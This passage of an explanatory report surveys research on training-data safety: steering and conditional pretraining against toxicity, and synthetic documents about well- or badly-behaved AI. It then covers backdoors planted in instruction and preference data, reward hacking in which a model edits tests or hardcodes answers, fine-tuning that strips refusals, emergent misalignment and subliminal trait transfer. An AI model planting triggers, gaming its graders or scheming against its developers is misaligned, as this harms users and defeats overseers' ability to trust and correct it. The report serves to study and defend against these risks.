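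To suppress it, they used steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it writes. They also tried an instruction in the prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Perspective then scored the models' continuations of prompts from two public tests, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only / 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only / 10% 4chan |
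|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

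The model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best at about 10% and was less effective at higher shares.

The strong-steering results overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also damaged it more. A fairer comparison is between models with similar loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both tests, with almost no extra loss.

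Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be chance.

These results suggest that cleaner text may not give a better chatbot, but they don't show that developers should add 4chan data. In the Microsoft study, GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of C4 pages toxic, so even the "clean" model probably learned from some abusive text, and an ordinary crawl may already contain enough to get the benefit. The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone running an open-weight model can switch off to get the more toxic version.

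### Why ignorance works for medicine

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite, since their model learned to refuse health questions more easily after they removed medical tokens from its training text. They also tested whether the filtered models could tell medical words from others by fitting a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier separated the two almost as well as it did with an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as models grew.

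They think refusing was easier because the medical words were unfamiliar to the model, whereas insults made of ordinary words would be familiar. When they kept the medical words in the text and only excluded them from the loss, the model refused slightly less often than the one trained on unfiltered text, which fits this explanation.

The case for keeping harmful text is therefore strongest for abusive text. It is weak for instructions on making a weapon, because the model still learns the information in them even if they are labelled.

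### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps harmful text in the corpus but tells the model which text it is:

1. A classifier scores each document or passage.
2. A program adds a marker to the text that scores as harmful, and sometimes a different marker to the rest.
3. The model trains on all of it, predicting each token from the marker and the text so far.
4. When someone uses the model, the developer's software supplies the good marker or steers away from the bad one.

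If a marker meaning "toxic" is placed before the abusive reply on the gardening forum, the model still learns how such replies continue, but it also learns to expect them after that marker. In the loss formula, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ becomes $p(x_t \mid m, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$, where $m$ is the marker.

*Safety Pretraining* cites a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues in which small models trained this way, with around 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models that had only been fine-tuned. Li and colleagues tested two other versions from 2023. MEDA writes the Perspective score next to the text, and INST adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. On ToxiGen, toxicity fell from 41.4 for the plain C4 model to 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST. On RealToxicityPrompts, it fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST. The prompts in that test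 are openings chosen to draw out toxic text, and perhaps they outweigh a marker for non-toxic text.

### Safety Pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* combines a marker with several ways of rewriting harmful text. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, and treated each page according to how harmful it was:

- **Scoring.** Two classifiers rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the higher score counts. Mild swearing earns a 1, while hate speech and violent threats earn a 5.
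- **Rewriting.** For pages that score 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B writes a new version that explains why the subject is sensitive. It may take the form of a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child.
- **Refusals.** Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
- **Moral education.** Llama then turns those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved.
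- **Tagging.** In text that scores as unsafe, a program inserts a special warning token at random places, amounting to 5% of the sequence.

Rewriting can lose information. One published example rewrites a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about "a postcard from a long time ago", and the published opening names neither the city nor the year. Rewrites from early prompts lost even more detail, so the researchers revised the prompts several times. Rewriting can also preserve a planted product claim, because the claim doesn't look harmful.

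The warning token is useful when the model writes. A method called Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the warning token would be after each one, and drops the half where it is most likely. It then chooses the most probable continuations from the rest. Here is an invented example for "People who prune in winter are":

| Next word | Probability | Chance that the warning token would follow | Result |
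|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.40 | 0.30 | Dropped |
| fools | 0.25 | 0.20 | Dropped |
| careful | 0.20 | 0.01 | Kept |
| patient | 0.15 | 0.02 | Kept |

The method drops half of the candidates even if all are harmless, so it can discard the best wording of an innocent sentence.

To test the result, the researchers gave all the models the same safety fine-tuning, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which undid much of that training, and measured how often they complied:

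| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning token and steering | 8.4% |

The second row is the paper's best evidence against simply deleting harmful text, because the model trained only on the safest pages complied more often than the one trained on everything. The researchers think the model trained on the safest pages had never learned what unsafe text looks like. They may be right, but the gap is only five points, and another training run could narrow it.

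The later rows are simpler to explain. The refusals taught the models the behaviour that the test measures, much earlier than fine-tuning would. The researchers say moral education gave the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 11.6 for the warning token.

The timing of the warning token seems to matter. When the researchers introduced it only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded after the mathematics training, almost four times as many as when the pretraining text also contained it. *Safety Pretraining* also reports no loss on general tasks, with an average over nine benchmarks of 42.8% for the unfiltered model and 42.9% for the model trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education.

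### Text about AI systems

Rewriting can also target what a chatbot learns about its own role. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may imitate those systems. *Alignment Pretraining*, a preprint from January 2026, describes an experiment on this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters.

For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI and hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. That share is so large that the list probably caught many documents that mention AI only in passing. The researchers trained two other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved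 either badly or well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. Synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503:

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
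|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as only adding them.

The researchers presented the two answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect confusion as much as misalignment. The added documents described the same situations as the test questions, so the fall to 9% may not show a general improvement. The 6% on situations without such documents is more convincing, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and they share a format. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than behaving well over a long task.

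Much of the difference remained after fine-tuning. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that exposure can make a behaviour easier to remove.

Developers may not need to repeat all of pretraining to get this benefit. After fine-tuning, a model trained on good examples only in an extra billion tokens at the end made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. The average score on seven ability tests fell by two to four points, depending on when the researchers added the examples. They trained each model only once, so some of that drop may be chance.

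### When the classifier is wrong

Most of these methods still need a classifier to find the harmful text. If the classifier misses a page, the page enters the corpus unchanged, whether the method is deletion, marking or rewriting. With marking, the model also learns that such text is normal, because the missed page has no marker.

False alarms have different effects. Suppose a million documents include 20,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones:

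| | Marked as harmful | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 | 931,000 |

Only 0.4% of the unmarked text is harmful, down from 2%, the same as if the developer had deleted the marked text. But three-quarters of the marked text is harmless. If much of that harmless text is dialect or medical advice, steering the model away from the marker will also steer it away from writing those, whereas deletion would only have removed some examples of them from the training data.

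A false alarm in *Safety Pretraining* could turn an innocent page into text that teaches a model to refuse innocent requests. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the researchers tried as a classifier, gave a page about robotic sunglasses a 4 for supposedly suggesting self-harm and exposure to radiation. A smaller model gave a page of children's Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The pair of classifiers they finally chose found 95% of the pages that GPT-4o mini had scored 1 or higher. The pair gave a score of 3 or higher to 75% of the pages that GPT-4o mini had scored that high. Many of the other 25% probably scored 1 or 2, so the pipeline would still have rewritten them.

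Li and colleagues treated everything from 4chan as toxic so that they didn't have to judge each post, but steering still needs labelled examples to find the toxicity direction. If blunt text is labelled as abusive, steering will suppress bluntness as well as abuse. Adding stories about well-behaved AI doesn't require a classifier for web pages, but it relies on language models to determine what counts as good behaviour in millions of documents, too many for people to check individually.

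Wrong labels can also distort the evaluation. In Li and colleagues' tests of MEDA and INST, Perspective labelled the training text and then scored the models' output. A model could do well by avoiding only the kinds of abuse that Perspective detects. Perspective would probably rate the remark about the new family at number 9 as clean both in the training text and in a model's output.

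## How fine-tuning data is gathered and corrupted

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so developers can check more of the data, but each bad example also makes up a larger share of it. A hundred planted conversations make up 2% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000, while a hundred planted pages are a tiny share of a web corpus.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with example answers. One example might pair "When should I prune my apple tree?" with "In late winter, while it is dormant." The model predicts the answer token by token, as in pretraining, but only the answer counts towards the loss:

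$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The model learns to imitate whatever answer the example contains, good or bad.

Preference training uses two answers to the same question. A rater might compare the answer above with "Just look it up" and choose the first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and its loss on a pair is

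$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the helpful answer scores 2 and the rude one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the rude answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the rude answer's score. The language model then generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs.

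Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that a program computes. Suppose the task is to write code that counts the trees on a map of an orchard. The model makes four attempts, a program tests each one, and only the first passes:

| Attempt | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.25 each |

Training makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four had passed or all four had failed, the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This is one reason Reflection dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard for its Beam model.

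### Who supplies the data and who checks it

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three ways to build a set of instructions and answers: combine existing datasets, have a language model write new examples, or have people write them. Preference training also needs raters, and reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders. The main suppliers are:

- **Contractors**, who write prompts and rank answers. In a public preference dataset from Anthropic, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers to it, as Rando and Tramèr explain in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).
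- **Users**, whose conversations and requests can become training data. OpenAI used prompts from its customers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*.
- **Public datasets**, such as Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of hundreds of tasks to which anyone may contribute.
- **Other models**, including earlier versions of the same one. An earlier Beam wrote the examples for Beam's supervised phase, and Reflection filtered them for correctness and quality.
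- **Automated graders**, which are programs or language models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Reflection collected several million tasks for Beam from open repositories, vendors and its own software, then cut them to nearly one million. The vendors' tasks were good but expensive, and the open ones needed extensive filtering. In four weeks of reinforcement learning, Beam produced more than 100 million attempts. At a minute each, one person would need about 190 years without a break to read them, so programs and other models have to do nearly all of the grading.

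### Poisoned instruction data

Wan and colleagues tested what an outsider could do by contributing to public datasets. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, including 100 planted examples that linked a film character's name to positive labels. They then gave the models negative or abusive texts that mentioned the character, taken from 13 tasks not in the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive or harmless, while its accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. A toxicity filter built on such a model would let through abuse that mentioned the name.

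The models misjudged 55.6% of the texts even when every planted example had a correct label. With incorrect labels, the model with 3 billion parameters misjudged texts at more than twice the rate of one with 770 million. But the largest model was the most robust in another test, where planted examples were meant to spoil the answers to any task that mentioned the name. It lost 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

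One defence is to remove the examples with the highest loss, since planted examples tend to be hard for a model to predict. In the experiment, removing 6.3% of the data caught half of the planted examples. Only about 50 of the roughly 315 examples removed (16%) were planted. After retraining, the model still misjudged 35.2% of the texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3%.

The timing of this check matters a lot. Wan and colleagues measured the loss after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had also learned the planted examples, and a developer would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of them.

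### Poison in two stages

Wan and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, but developers usually continue with preference training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows planted examples through both stages in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The supervised data had 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In some of the refusal examples, the researchers added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

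Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough. The models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and hardly any that didn't. (As in pretraining, the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share, so adding clean data may not help much.)

Clean preference training brought compliance close to zero, perhaps because its data taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. The protection failed when the preference data was poisoned as well. These are the results for the smallest model with DPO:

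| Refusals altered | Preference pairs altered | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's dataset, which has about 42,500 of the relevant kind. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of them, the second row involves about 640 altered examples and the last row about 450.

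Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it. The table alone can't show this, because poisoned preference pairs also teach the behaviour by themselves. Their reward-model results are better evidence, because altering 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect when the supervised data was clean but worked in the larger models when the supervised data was poisoned too.

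Two other results suggest that the threat is more limited. When the researchers put a clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages, the poisoned reward model could no longer restore the backdoor, so DPO may have removed much of it after all. When two attackers used different triggers, the one planted in the supervised data had little or no effect on the finished model. The danger therefore comes mainly from one attacker, or several who cooperate, poisoning both datasets, and a developer who tested each dataset separately could still miss such an attack.

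### Hostile and mistaken raters

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who works as a rater. They added a trigger to some prompts in Anthropic's preference data and swapped their chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models and chat models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Poisoning just 0.5% of the labels, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the less harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. That is below the 50% expected by chance, so the model tended to prefer the harmful answer. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% of the labels were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

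Corrupting the finished chat model took about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100. If 100 raters each labeled an equal share, one of them could supply the 0.5% with half of their labels, but five would have to work together to supply the 5%. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the model is harder to corrupt because RLHF already has to cope with wrong labels, since raters often disagree, and because the attacker doesn't control the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning. About 3% was enough when reinforcement learning ran twice over the data, or when the attacker targeted a single topic.

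The 5% figure is only a rough guide. Sanderson and colleagues also altered 5% of the preference pairs, but this had almost no effect without poisoned supervised data. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned conversations in their supervised data, which might explain the difference, though they report that the attack also works without them. The two studies used different models and measured harm differently, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

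Searching for harmful text would not find the attacker's labels, because the dataset is supposed to contain harmful requests. A simple precaution is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that no single attacker can both insert the trigger and choose the harmful answer.

Most bad labels are probably honest mistakes. If raters make different mistakes, these partly cancel out, but a mistake they share becomes part of the reward. For example, if most raters trust confident answers too readily, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to sound confident. The risk is greater with an automated grader, which may repeat the same mistake millions of times.

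### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the tests for the orchard task use only three maps. A program that stores the three correct totals and prints the right one will pass without counting any trees. If 10 of 100 attempts count the trees and 30 use stored totals, all 40 get the same reward, so three-quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating.

Reflection's report on Beam describes this problem, known as reward hacking. A model can change the tests, write the expected results into its code, or exploit faults in the testing software. For programming tasks, Reflection therefore had a second model check passing attempts for cheating, and the attempts it flagged received no credit for correctness.

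The judge examined only the final code. Reflection also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs of cheating but did not train on the results. During the run, Reflection updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new tricks, and removed tasks where it had seen cheating. A new trick can presumably earn rewards until someone notices it, so the judge reduces cheating but does not eliminate it.

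Computed rewards have one advantage over raters. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a developer who uses only rule-based rewards needs no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison. But somebody still has to write the tasks and tests. If a task from a public repository has a faulty test, the model will learn from the fault whether or not anyone planted it.

### How customers can weaken refusals

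A developer may spend months training a model to refuse harmful requests, and someone else can then fine-tune it again. Some providers let customers upload examples and train a private copy of a model on the provider's computers. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own hardware.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both cases. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got a 5, the most harmful rating:

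| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another general dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

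Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The results for the Alpaca and Dolly datasets matter more for ordinary customers, who may weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless lessons, for instance, might never test how it responds to a request for malware. Malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

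Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or because training it to be more helpful works against its tendency to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would make refusals easy both to lose and to recover.

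### Whether newer models hold up better

Newer open-weight models still become less likely to refuse harmful requests when fine-tuned on harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics made them substantially less safe, though harmful data did more damage. *Safety Pretraining* also found a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

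Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on existing harmless datasets caused a "comparatively modest" loss of safety. They also note that moderation tools flag examples in some of these datasets, so part of the loss may come from data that was not entirely harmless. Overall, the evidence suggests that the problem persists but that its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the training settings.

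These newer models have at most 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so neither set of results shows how well the largest commercial models of 2026 keep refusing harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes them. A provider also controls the training procedure and can add safeguards that someone working with downloaded weights would leave out.

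### How providers screen uploads and test the result

A provider can screen the examples that a customer uploads, add examples of its own, and test the finished model. OpenAI already screened uploads in 2023, but its check blocked none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. The researchers also ran several moderation tools on the same examples:

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
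|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify, an open-source classifier | 6% | 27% |

GPT-4, working from a written policy, flagged all 100 examples. A provider can run such a judge on every upload, because an upload is tiny compared with a web corpus. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so OpenAI's checks may well have improved since. Customers may not want a provider to inspect private or commercially sensitive data. A more basic limit of screening is that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

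Providers can also mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. In both cases the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

Finally, a provider can test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests and withhold it if it answers too many. This should catch most accidental damage, because a model that has lost its refusals tends to answer ordinary harmful requests. The test is less reliable against a backdoor. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the requests in their standard test, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a trigger.

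Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model privately can skip all of these checks. The developer can publish safer training software, but users don't have to run it. Once the model's refusals are gone, it is limited mainly by what it learned in pretraining.

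## Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that changes behaviour

A provider that screens uploads usually judges one example at a time. Even if it judged every example correctly, it could approve a dataset that Betley and colleagues built in 2025. The dataset has 90 questions about personal matters, such as the assistant's favourite composer, and every answer fits the biography of Adolf Hitler. "Wagner" is a harmless answer, and most of the others presumably are too.

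In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on these 90 examples and 3,000 ordinary ones. When a question used the same unusual formatting as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were malicious or harmful. Without the formatting, it behaved normally. No single answer in the 90 identifies Hitler, though someone who saw them all together might recognise him.

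### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known case, also from Betley and colleagues, involves computer code. Their dataset has 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, and each answer contains a security hole that the user didn't ask for and isn't told about. A perfect reader would notice the holes but might attribute them to bad programming. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

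They also built two control datasets, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a later benchmark, lists at 6,000 examples each:

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

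The first and third datasets have identical answers, so a screener who read only the answers could not tell them apart. Betley and colleagues suggest that the educational examples do less harm because a well-meaning assistant could have written them.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, and this is the fairer estimate.

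Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, and repeated the training once. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters.

Smaller models can still become misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment after training on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. The format of the data also seems to matter. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code without changing its content, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half.

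Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot when screening data.

### Three accounts of the cause

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest one activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

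They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give someone insecure code without a warning, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on the training examples. It would also make the model answer more like a villain on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

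Li and colleagues reject this account. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training example in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A model simply told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. They also found that the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on medical advice had almost nothing in common with the direction in one trained on insecure code.

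These results are evidence against the model switching completely to one evil character, but villainous features could still become active mainly on prompts resembling the training data. A prompt's distance from that data predicts where the bad answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis instead of just more insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) offers a third explanation. Costa and Vicente had models answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers became more extreme and less consistent, as if the models had lost some of their ability to keep characters apart.

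### Repairs that can hide the problem

The misalignment looks easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

Developers can also stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, one of the copies had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned than its control.

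Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs remove the misalignment or only make it harder to find. They asked GPT-4o the same eight questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the insecure-code data:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
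| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless data made the problem almost disappear in the ordinary test but hardly reduced it under the coding instruction. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better. When a developer unknowingly collects bad examples, they are usually mixed with good ones, so the first row is probably closest to what happens in practice.

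The educational dataset was also less safe than the original tests suggested. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### A preference for cats in a list of numbers

A careful reader can at least find the fault in insecure code. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the examples contain no fault to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

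1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any continuation that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

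The student model often names the animal the teacher prefers. It picked up this preference even though the filter in the original experiments was fairly strict, removing 23–38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits, including misalignment, through code and written reasoning.

The strength of the effect varies greatly. Nief and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to the original. At rank 8, each narrow matrix has 4,000 × 8 = 32,000 entries, so LoRA trains 64,000 numbers in total.

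With a teacher that favoured wolves, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when tested without the training system prompt. With another system prompt, used in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

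Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That makes it an unreliable way to secretly give a model a trait, but it could still happen by accident because many people fine-tune with LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the GPT models in the original study.

### Why the starting model matters

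Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models through numbers. Their theoretical argument also assumes that teacher and student start with the same parameters. A toy model with one parameter, $w$, shows the idea. Suppose its number output is $3w$ and its liking for cats is $2w$:

| | $w$ | Number output | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
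| Teacher, changed to like cats more | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Student after copying the numbers | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The student trained only on numbers, but fitting them required changing $w$, the parameter that also controls its liking for cats. In a different model, where the liking for cats was $-2w$, the same training would have lowered that liking.

With many parameters, let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how much each output on the number prompts changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether this is towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes:

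$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

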